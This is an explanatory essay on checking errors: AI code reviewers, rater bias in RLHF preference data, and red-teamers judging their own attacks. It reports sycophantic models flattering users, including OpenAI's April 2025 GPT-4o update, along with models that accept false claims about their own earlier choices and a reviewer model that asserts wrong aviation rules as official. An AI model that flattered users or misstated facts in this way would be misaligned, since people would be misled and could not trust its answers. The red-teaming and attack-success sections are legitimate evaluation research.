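| What the program got wrong | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity charges | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Start of the "gas day" in energy trading | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Check digit in a ship's identification number | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
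| Fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Which medical codes cannot be the main diagnosis | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The reviewers found the bug in 57 of 100 reviews, while the written scenarios caught every bug in all three experiments. The scenarios had an unfair advantage because Zietsman knew where the bugs were when writing them, so the differences between bugs are more informative. The aircraft program had swapped the reserves for the two kinds of aircraft, and in all five reviews Claude stated that the swapped figures were the official rule.

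These experiments tested models, but the same limit applies to people. A checker can find an error only if it conflicts with another part of the work or with something the checker knows or looks up. If the analyst has never opened the document that contains the charity's definition of a household, a report that uses the wrong definition will look as good as one that uses the right definition. Reading the report more carefully won't help, and neither will a colleague who hasn't seen the document, so one person with the right document can do better than two people without it.

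Checklists are a weaker standard because they list what to check but don't give the right answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces forcing techniques to medicine and aviation, where checklists slow people down, but it doesn't report how many more errors a checklist catches. Engineers trained in Humphrey's method caught more defects before compiling, but the training changed several habits at once, so the gain may not be due to checklists alone. In principle, a checklist should help most with omissions, since it names things that ought to be there. But people can skip items, and staff in the hospital simulation typically carried out only one of the seven items in a double check.

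### How much checking is worth the time

*AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong AI answers only when checking took less effort than doing the task unaided. Lijo models this trade-off in *Counting the Bandages*.

Let q be the chance that a draft contains an error, and k the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there. Repairing an error costs R minutes, and missing it costs someone c minutes later. Lijo assumes that a checker who looks for V minutes finds an existing error with probability

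1 − e^(−V/k)

Each extra minute is then less likely to reveal an error than the one before. The checker should stop when another minute of looking would save less than a minute on average, which happens at

V = k · ln(q / t), where t = k / (c − R)

If q is below the threshold t, checking isn't worth the time at all.

Lijo assumes that finding an error in the arrears report takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes 10 minutes, and missing it loses the charity 600 minutes. With these figures, t is 5/590, or 0.85%.

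| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Drafts with an error after the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

A better model therefore saves the analyst time, but the charity gets no fewer errors until the model is so good that checking isn't worthwhile. At an error rate of 10%, checking, repairs and missed errors add up to about 18 minutes per draft. If the analyst believes the rate is 1% and checks for only 0.8 minutes, the total is about 52 minutes. Overestimating the error rate by a factor of ten wastes only about seven minutes. To be 95% confident that the rate is below the threshold where checking stops being worthwhile, the analyst would need to check about 352 drafts and find no errors.

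The best checking time also depends on who loses time when an error is missed. If the analyst loses only 60 of the 600 minutes, the analyst's own threshold for checking rises to 5/50, or 10%. An analyst who considered only their own time would not check a draft with a 10% chance of error, although the charity would want them to spend 12 minutes checking it.

In the model, anyone who looks for long enough will find the error. That isn't true when the error comes from a definition the analyst has misunderstood. Reading the charity's own definition might reveal the mistake in a minute, so what the analyst checks can matter more than how long they spend checking.

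Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers rather than people. When the reviewer knew the drafter's true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but it nearly always checked either everything or nothing. At a 2% error rate, it checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews, and at 10% and above it checked every figure in every review. In the tests that also misstated the error rate, the reviewer corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a source line that exposed the error. The 16 uncorrected errors were all in reviews where it never looked at such a line.

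### Why people miss rare errors

In Lijo's model, people check less when errors are rare because checking is less worthwhile. People also miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people who searched images for targets missed 7% of them when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have found the same effect in airport baggage screeners and radiologists.

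*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading explanation for why people miss rare targets. When targets are rare, people require more evidence before calling something a target, and they may also give up searching sooner. In some of the experiments the paper reviews, the effect appeared only when people got feedback on every answer, presumably because this taught them how rare targets were. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses to wandering attention.

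Reading a report differs from searching an X-ray, but an analyst who has found no errors in the last 50 drafts may well expect none in the next. If so, people could catch a smaller share of a better model's errors.

### Planting errors

One remedy is to make errors less rare by planting some. Airport security software adds fake weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags and tells screeners at once when they have spotted one. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a similar method on students searching for particular letters. In one experiment with 32 students, planted targets raised the detection rate for real targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant rise in false alarms.

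The planted targets have to resemble the real ones. When the researchers planted only one of two letters, students got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that planting drew their attention to shapes like the planted letter rather than making them inspect more of each image. Planting wrong totals in the arrears report might therefore not help the checker find wrong definitions.

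Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, came closest to testing whether this method can replace a second person. They had untrained volunteers search for simple shapes in noisy images. Each image went to either two people or one, and those who searched alone also saw many extra images with planted targets, so their workload matched that of the pairs. In the more realistic of two experiments, people searching alone found more targets than the pairs but also raised more false alarms, and were about equally good at telling targets from other shapes. This gives some support for using the method instead of a second person, but only 14 people did the initial searching, and others reviewed what they had flagged, so nobody was really checking alone.

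Planted errors also let people estimate their own detection rate. Suppose a program plants 20 errors in the analyst's reports and keeps a list so it can remove them later. The analyst finds 14 of them, or 70%, along with 21 real errors. If the real errors are equally hard to find, there were about 21/0.7 = 30 of them, and about nine remain. But 20 planted errors is a small sample, so the true detection rate could be from about 46% to 88%, which would leave between three and 25 real errors.

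The analyst should also count false alarms. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) recommends including cases already confirmed to be correct. Lavinda tried this on a chatbot, not on people. At first, the chatbot caught three of five altered chemistry results and also raised speculative doubts about the correct one.

### Pauses, warnings and confidence scores

The evidence for waiting before rereading is weak. The small 1993 proofreading experiment found a benefit from a two-week delay, but a larger experiment found none from a one-week delay. Much shorter pauses may help people who trust a model too much. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people whose trust in an AI was above eight out of ten had to wait ten seconds after seeing its answer before deciding, and their accuracy improved. But Becker and colleagues report that making people wait before responding doesn't eliminate the problem with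 rare targets.

Showing people how confident a model is can also make their checking worse. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, a verdict with a confidence score made raters less accurate when the model was wrong.

Warning the checker does little to help. In *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research* (Akter, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), six analysts assigned topics to school improvement plans. Their labels matched the AI's 55% of the time when they couldn't see the AI's suggestions and 73% when they could. When the researchers also warned them that the suggestions might bias their judgement, agreement was still 71%, and they worked faster than without the warning. Lijo's AI reviewer responded to a warning in much the same way. Lijo gave it a falsely low error rate for the drafter and told it to treat such claims as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, it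 called the rate unverified but checked nothing.

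## Raters who write the prompt and grade the answer

A rater who misses an error may help teach it to a model that millions of people use, whereas an error the housing analyst misses affects one report. Many raters write a prompt and choose the better of two answers to it, and often nobody else checks that choice either. This is not quite self-review, because the raters didn't write the answers. But they may already have an opinion about what the answer should be, so they can reward a model for agreeing with them.

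### How developers collect preference data

Preference data record which of several answers a person liked best. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected such data. Online workers asked a model for help with any text-based task. At each turn they saw two replies and chose the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. For a second dataset, workers tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. In both datasets, the person who held the conversation also rated the replies.

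The researchers selected workers for how well they wrote and conversed, because they guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well. About 20 prolific workers produced around 80% of the data, so one person's opinions could affect a noticeable share of it. When the researchers rated a sample of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They had told workers that lying isn't helpful, but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. Workers often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work.

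Other developers have divided the roles differently. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed what five companies had published about their preference data. Two research datasets from 2025 show further arrangements. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* had 3,603 annotators in five countries, and *IndoPref* is in Indonesian.

| Preference data | Who wrote the prompts | Who rated the answers |
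| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2022 | The rater | The same person |
| OpenAI's InstructGPT, 2022 | Mostly customers | About 40 contractors |
| Meta's Llama 2, 2023 | The rater | The same person |
| *Cultivating Pluralism*, 2025 | Researchers at first, then the rater | The same people throughout |
| *IndoPref*, 2025 | In many cases, specialist prompt writers | Two separate groups of annotators |

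For Llama 3, Meta also had some raters improve the answer they had chosen, either by editing it or by telling the model what to fix. Meta then ranked the improved version above the original in its data, so these raters had helped produce the answer that ranked higher.

Chalkidis found that companies had become less open about how they use raters. Anthropic says that for Claude 4 it hired workers through outside firms to choose between model outputs, but Chalkidis found nothing recent on who writes the prompts. OpenAI's documents for models from GPT-4 to GPT-5 (August 2025) add almost nothing about raters. Companies also use models to produce more of their training data, so people's ratings may matter less than they did in 2022. These documents don't show how much current models learn from people who rate answers to prompts they wrote themselves.

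### Why the asker's opinion doesn't average out

Suppose a rater gives an answer the score

q + b·a

Here q is the answer's quality, a is 1 if the answer agrees with the rater's opinion and 0 otherwise, and b is how much the rater rewards agreement. This formula and the numbers below are only an illustration.

Suppose someone who wrongly believes that rent arrears are rising asks a model why. One answer accepts the premise and has a quality of 6. Another points out that arrears have fallen and has a quality of 7. Raters add b = 2 points to an answer that agrees with their own belief, and a share p of them believe that arrears are rising. On average, the answer that accepts the premise gains b·p points and the one that corrects it gains b(1 − p).

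| Who rates the answers | Accepts the premise | Corrects the premise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The asker (p = 1) | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Strangers, 80% of whom share the belief | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Strangers, 50% of whom share the belief | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Strangers, 20% of whom share the belief | 6.4 | 8.6 |

If askers rate their own answers, agreeing with the asker raises the rating every time, whatever the asker believes. If strangers rate the answers instead and are evenly divided on the question, half will favor the asker's view and half the opposite view, so their biases cancel out. A reward model learns from many comparisons at once, so the biases cancel even if only one stranger rates each comparison. But strangers give little protection against popular misconceptions, because most of them will make the same mistake as the asker.

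Strangers may also reward agreement if they put themselves in the asker's place. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with or flatter people more than they should. In one, 804 people read about a conflict and imagined being the person who had asked an AI about it. Users of an online forum had judged that person to be in the wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model. In both, people rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than answers that didn't take their side.

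Raters are often told to think like the user. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), for example, outside annotators had to assess each conversation as if they had taken part in it. This may help them judge whether an answer is useful, but it could also bring back some of the bias that using outside annotators was supposed to remove.

Raters who share a bias will still agree with each other. The two groups in *IndoPref* agreed almost perfectly on whether answers were relevant (0.965, where 1 is perfect agreement), but that doesn't rule out a shared bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that stressful working conditions could create such a bias by changing what all the raters reward.

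### How training can magnify a small bias

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* summarises earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people's recorded preferences favour answers that match the user's views. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out mathematically what happens when developers train a model on such preferences.

In their account, training makes each answer more likely in proportion to e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard the developer pushes the model towards high rewards. In the simplest case, all answers that accept a false premise get one reward and all answers that correct it get another. If accepting the premise earns g more, then

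odds of accepting after training = odds before × e^(βg)

Suppose the model accepts false premises 20% of the time before training, which is odds of 0.25. If βg is 1, the share rises to 40%. If the developer optimizes three times as hard against the same reward model, it rises to 83%, because the extra training amplifies the raters' bias even though the bias itself hasn't changed. A model that starts out accepting only 1% of false premises would reach about 3% in the first case and 17% in the second, so a model that rarely accepts false premises to begin with is harder to corrupt.

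In practice, rewards vary from one answer to the next, and Shapira and colleagues show that a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can be enough to increase sycophancy under strong pressure. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. The penalty would be just large enough to keep this training from increasing sycophancy, so the model would keep whatever sycophancy it already had.

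### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation.

OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People who press these buttons are nearly always rating an answer to their own question. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

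The checks before release failed partly because they measured approval too. OpenAI had tried the new model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers, and how much they used the model. A model that has learned to please users will tend to do well on such a test, much as a program will pass a test if its programmer wrote both with the same misunderstanding. The company's automatic tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

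Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They also wrote their own prompts and judged the answers, so people who do both can still notice the problem. But unlike ordinary users, they were looking for faults. OpenAI released the model anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users seem to like the model.

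We can't tell from this episode how much harm the thumbs-up signal did by itself. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and described its explanation as an early assessment.

### When people prefer the less accurate model

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared approval with accuracy more directly. They gave GPT-5.4-mini three different sets of instructions. The "objective" version was to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, and the other two were to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. A fourth version had no special instructions. All four did about equally well on an ordinary knowledge test, but not when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer:

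| Version of the model | Correct on the knowledge test | Correct after the user argued back | Accepted the user's framing of a situation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 20.3% |
| No special instructions | 54.3% | 59.6% | 50.5% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 58.8% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 71.6% |

In the first of two experiments, 200 people each talked with one of the four versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. They rated the objective version lowest. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the version without special instructions.

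In the second experiment, 198 people drafted two emails and revised them with the model's feedback. The final emails were about equally good whichever version they used. A developer who chose between the four versions on approval alone would therefore have rejected the most reliable one without getting better emails.

Naveed and Fain did not show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers. They measured accuracy on one set of tasks and approval on another, and the policy questions had no correct answer. The objective version may also have sounded colder, so people could have been reacting to its tone. Strangers did not rate the same conversations, so we don't know whether they would have liked the objective version more than the people who talked to it did.

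Other experiments suggest why people like agreeable models. In Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging model tended to say that its advice was the most objective. A single preference rating combines these reasons, so a reward model trained on such ratings can't separate them.

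More agreement doesn't always bring more approval. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions, many of them after talking to an AI. The ordinary model was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the person was already inclined to do. When the researchers widened this gap to 59 points, people found the model less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, found that trust in a model first rose and then fell as it gave more validation.

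Naveed and Fain's results fit this pattern, since people rated neither sycophantic version significantly higher than the one without special instructions. In the formula, b seems to shrink as a model becomes more agreeable. Users' approval may therefore limit extreme flattery but would still favour a fairly agreeable model over one that corrects people.

### Raters who don't notice that their choice has changed

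Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people who rate AI answers show choice blindness, the failure to notice that a researcher has swapped one's choice. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's 2022 data. After some pairs, a new page presented an answer as the one they had chosen, and they explained why it was better. Four times per person, it was actually the answer they had rejected.

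Participants explicitly objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One participant, comparing answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star, chose the one that mentioned Venus. The participant was then shown the other answer in its place, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and sun. The participant praised that answer for being specific and accurate.

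The 91% figure probably overstates how often people failed to notice the swaps. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the person's explanation said they had not picked that answer. Some explanations fitted the original choice better than the swapped one, and 40% of the participants showed some awareness of the swaps, often only afterwards. The new page also showed only one answer, with no label for whether it had been on the left or the right. People would presumably have noticed more often if they could see both answers side by side. With only 50 participants, the study can't show how the rate would vary among trained raters.

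Failing to recognise a choice is also different from missing an error. A rater may forget which of two mediocre answers they picked and still spot a wrong date in either. The experiment is more relevant to raters who review their own ratings. If someone clicks the wrong button and later sees only the answer they supposedly chose, they may well find reasons to defend it.

Raters' choices can also change when nobody is tricking them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. If we ignore ties, the formula for experts who judge the same case twice implies that about one choice in five went against the rater's usual preference.

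Replacing raters with models doesn't reliably solve the problem. Wu had fifteen models choose between answers, then told them in a neutral tone that they had chosen the other one. Nine models almost always corrected the false statement, but the rest accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. The nine could often correct it just by rereading their own explanation. When the models had given a choice without an explanation, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of the false statements, up from 1.5%. In a separate test, Wu reported the models' choices correctly but told them that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider. The typical model changed its choice 91% of the time.

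### How many bad ratings a reward model can absorb

Wu also trained reward models on Anthropic's data after reversing some of the preferences at random. Wu measured how much higher, on average, each model scored the preferred answer than the rejected one. This margin halved in a small model when 16.3% of the preferences were reversed, and in a model 23 times larger when 32.6% were. Both models are far smaller than the best language models, so the percentages may not apply to the reward models that companies use.

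Developers usually measure how often the reward model picks the same answer as people did. This rate hardly changed, dropping by less than one percentage point in the smaller model when 10% of the preferences were reversed. Suppose 80 out of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B. Reversing 30% of their choices at random leaves 62 votes for A and 38 for B, so A still wins, but by a much smaller margin.

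Random mistakes are therefore less dangerous than a bias that pushes everyone in the same direction. If 35 of the 80 people who preferred A had chosen B because it agreed with them, B would have won by 55 to 45. It also matters which comparisons raters get wrong. In Wu's experiment, reversing the 30% of comparisons with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left most of it intact. Raters are presumably most likely to make mistakes when two answers are close.

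The choice-blindness experiment measured how often people overlook a swap made by a researcher. Ordinary rating has no such swaps, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how close real data come to these limits.

### Raters who let a model choose

Some raters may let a language model choose for them. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that as many as 40% of workers on one platform used language models to summarise texts. Summarising takes more effort than choosing between two answers, so the share among raters could be quite different. Raters who copy a model's choice pass its preferences on as their own, a more extreme version of what happens when raters see a model's suggestions.

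Software that detects AI-written text can't check ratings, because a rating is only a click. Zhang and colleagues instead check whether a rater's choices contain any information that a model's choices don't. The developer has a model answer the same questions and groups the questions by the model's answer. Within each group, a rater gains a point for agreeing with another rater on the same question and loses a point if their answer matches the other rater's answer to a randomly chosen question.

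Suppose the model prefers answer A on ten questions, and a rater, Ana, prefers A on seven of them and B on three. A rater who copies the model picks A every time and agrees with Ana on 70% of the questions. Picking A would also match a randomly chosen answer of Ana's 70% of the time, so the copier scores zero. An honest rater who also picks A seven times might agree with Ana on eight of the ten questions. They would agree 58% of the time by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so the honest rater scores 0.22 (0.80 − 0.58).

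Zhang and colleagues tested this method on 10,461 comparisons of AI answers, after replacing some of the raters with simulated cheats that either copied GPT-4 or answered carelessly. A randomly chosen real rater scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat about 85% of the time, compared with 65% to 70% for older methods. The method is accurate enough for deciding whose work to examine, but not for dismissing anyone.

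The method works best if the developer correctly guesses which model the cheats use. It is designed to catch people who copy a model outright or answer at random, and may miss someone who forms an opinion first and then blends it with the model's.

The method also needs at least two people to rate the same answers. When raters hold their own conversations, as they did for Anthropic, each rater compares different answers. The developer would have to pay someone else to rate a sample again, and that person might disagree with an honest rater simply because they didn't know what the rater had wanted.

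### What only the asker knows

The best reason to let people rate answers to their own prompts is that they know things they didn't put in the prompt. Suppose a tenant asks for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. A stranger may prefer the firmer of two drafts, without knowing that the tenant wants to renew the lease next month and keep the landlord friendly. The tenant could have said this in the prompt, but people leave out a lot that seems obvious to them.

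Outsiders can miss what a writer feels. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared annotators' labels for the emotions in people's posts with the writers' own labels. Even with emotions grouped into broad categories, a typical annotator identified 60% of the emotions the writer had reported if their backgrounds were similar, and 56% if they were different. Recruiting raters who resemble the users would therefore help only a little.

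Outsiders can also score inconsistently. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) found that a single outsider's score for someone else's conversation was close to useless on most of the qualities it measured, largely because some raters were stricter than others. The raters agreed more on how the conversations ranked. So if outsiders do the rating, it seems wiser to have them compare answers than score each one.

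Anthropic's data also show signs of a gap between askers and strangers. Wu's participants, who were strangers to the conversations, agreed with the original workers' choices only 56.1% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with them about 63% of the time. Some of this disagreement arises because individuals' judgements are inconsistent. Two people with the same preferences, each as changeable as the ten who repeated their judgements after three days, would agree about 68% of the time. The remaining gap could come from what the askers knew, their liking for answers that agreed with them, or differences between the sets of answers.

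A developer could split the grading between the asker and a stranger. The asker would write down what they wanted before seeing any answers, then judge only which answer met that need. The stranger would check the facts, using a version of the question that left out the asker's opinion. This keeps the asker's knowledge and gives their opinion less influence over whether an answer counts as correct. But it needs two people for each comparison, and the developer must still decide what to do when the more useful answer is less accurate.

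Researchers could measure the bias by having askers and strangers rate the same pairs of answers to factual questions. In each pair, one answer would accept a mistaken belief of the asker's and the other would correct it. Because the correct answer is known, the asker's insight into what they wanted shouldn't matter much, so it would be a sign of bias if askers favored the mistaken answer more than strangers did. The data for *Cultivating Pluralism* almost allow this comparison, since the same people rated answers to set prompts and to their own. But they always did the set prompts first, and the two kinds of prompt covered different topics.

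## Red-teamers who score their own attacks

Suppose the housing charity puts a chatbot on its website and hires a red-teamer to try to make it misbehave. The red-teamer asks for a neighbour's address, gets one and records a success. But if the chatbot invented the address, it has leaked nothing and the success is a false alarm. The same reply may also say, wrongly, that landlords can evict tenants without notice. A red-teamer looking for leaked addresses could easily overlook this, which would be a miss.

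The model wrote the reply, but the red-teamer produced the attack, so a red-teamer who decides whether the attack worked is reviewing their own work. A false alarm makes the model look more dangerous than it is and leads developers to try to fix a fault that isn't there. A miss leaves the fault in place, and the charity's records will suggest that someone has tested for it.

### Pay, effort and intent

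A red-teamer who earns a bonus for each successful attack has a reason to score their own attacks generously. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 works on red-teaming, 38 of which relied on people. The incentives ranged from fixed payments and prize money to appeals to help make AI safer.

Fixed pay removes the reason to exaggerate, but it can give people a reason to hurry. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an exercise at Anthropic in which most attackers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations they completed. Some produced many near-identical attacks, which let them finish conversations faster. People who work this way may also read the replies less closely, and could make both kinds of error.

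Effort probably causes more false alarms than misses. Someone who has spent an hour on one conversation may want something to show for it, just as the analyst wants the arrears report finished.

Attackers know what they were trying to get, so they may read a harmful meaning into a vague reply or overlook a kind of harm they weren't looking for. Knowing the intent also doesn't help them tell whether a harmful-looking answer is accurate. Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure that their attackers had the expertise to judge replies about explosives or illegal drugs. They also found that the model had made up some of the personal details it gave out, including an address that doesn't exist.

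### Anthropic's 2022 exercise

The exercise involved 324 people, who made 38,961 attacks on models that are now long out of date. Attackers chose the more harmful of two replies at each turn, then rated their own success from 0 to 4 at the end of the conversation. Most ratings were near the top or bottom of the scale, and attackers reported success about 35% of the time.

Ganguli and colleagues then tested whether other people would agree. They took 500 attacks on each of two models and had three reviewers rate each attack on the same scale. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which compares how often raters agree with how often they would agree by chance:

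kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa was 0.32 for the attacker and the three reviewers together. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted ratings of 3 or 4 as successes and lower ones as failures, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker.

If we assume that 35% of all ratings were successes, two raters would agree 54.5% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.55 means that two reviewers agreed about 80% of the time. The 0.49 is roughly an average over six pairs of raters, three of which include the attacker, so kappa for those three pairs must have been about 0.43. An attacker and a reviewer therefore agreed about 74% of the time. Attackers disagreed with reviewers more often than reviewers disagreed with each other, but most of the disagreement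 would have been there without the attackers.

The paper doesn't report whether attackers rated their attacks higher or lower than the reviewers did, and outsiders can't work it out because the published data include the attackers' ratings but not the reviewers'. The paper also doesn't establish which side was right, since the researchers had no correct answers to compare either group with. The attackers may have been too generous, or they may have noticed harms that the reviewers missed.

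The choice of judge also affected one of the paper's main findings. Larger models were no harder to attack than smaller ones according to the attackers' own ratings, but models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew according to an automatic harmlessness score. However, that score came from a reward model trained on the attackers' choices between replies, and Anthropic had trained the RLHF models to score well on it. Their better scores may partly show that they had learned to do well on this particular measure.

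### Software as the judge

Researchers now often let software decide whether an attack succeeded. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful. Only 13 used human judges, often alongside software. Five papers developed their own definition of harm, 23 gave none, and most of the others relied on definitions or tools from earlier work.

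To see how much the judge matters, Wan and colleagues gave the same replies to eight automatic judges. The replies came from two older models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, which each received 520 harmful requests. One of the researchers had also labelled all 1,040 replies without seeing the software's verdicts, and counted 48 as successful attacks. These are the results for five of the judges:

| Judge | Successful attacks found, of 48 | False alarms | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 |
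| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The researcher | 48 | 0 | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Search for phrases such as "I cannot" | 41 | 27 | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 45 | 20 | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 13 | 45 | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o, given written criteria | 39 | 8 | 4.4% | 4.6% |

Llama 2 looked more vulnerable than Llama 3 under the HarmBench classifier but less vulnerable under OpenAI's moderation tool. Only the second difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researcher's labels showed little difference between the two models.

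Some of these disagreements came from different ideas of harm. OpenAI's tool has no category for misinformation, which accounts for 23 of its 35 misses. Others were mistakes by the tool, which was given only the replies, not the requests, and flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The tool found only about a quarter of the successful attacks, but its false alarms made up for its misses, so the overall attack success rate it reported, 5.6%, was close to the researcher's 4.6%.

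The measured success rate also depends on the cutoff. When GPT-4o scored harmfulness from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% if only a 5 did.

The choice of judge matters most when two models or methods are close. When the difference was large, the judges agreed on which was better. All eight found Wan and colleagues' second method of attack more successful than the first, by 58 to 91 percentage points. The researcher's labels are also only one person's view. Wan and colleagues point out that an annotator may accept a false claim about an unfamiliar country because it sounds plausible.

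### When success rates are comparable

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue that many comparisons of success rates don't support the conclusions people draw from them. A comparison is meaningful only if both rates measure the same thing and measure it accurately.

One study they criticise fails the first condition. It judged a single reply to each request for one method, but the most promising of 392 replies for the other. If a model gives a harmful reply 1% of the time, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 replies will be harmful. Similarly, a red-teamer who reports only the best of many attempts will report a higher success rate than one who reports every attempt, even if both judge each reply correctly.

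The requests themselves can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' rules. One simply asked how creators of adult content manage their online presence. Of the ten about political activities, they thought only one would clearly breach OpenAI's policy if the model complied. A red-teamer who writes a harmless request like these may count a helpful answer as a successful attack, and so will a judge who only looks for a refusal.

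To see how a judge's errors distort the rate, let α be the share of attacks that really succeed, d the judge's detection rate and f the share of failed attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes. On average, the reported success rate will be

d·α + f·(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two models, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. The reported success rates are still 60% for one model and 46% for the other, because the judge makes different errors on each. On the first model, it counts 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed ones as successes. On the second, it counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones.

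When few attacks succeed, false alarms can make up most of the reported successes. Suppose 2% of attacks on the charity's chatbot really work, and the red-teamer recognises 90% of these but also counts 5% of the failures as successes. The reported success rate will be 6.7%, and nearly three-quarters of the reported successes will be false alarms. If the developers then halve the true rate to 1%, the reported rate falls to only about 5.9%, so the charity might conclude that the repair had hardly worked.

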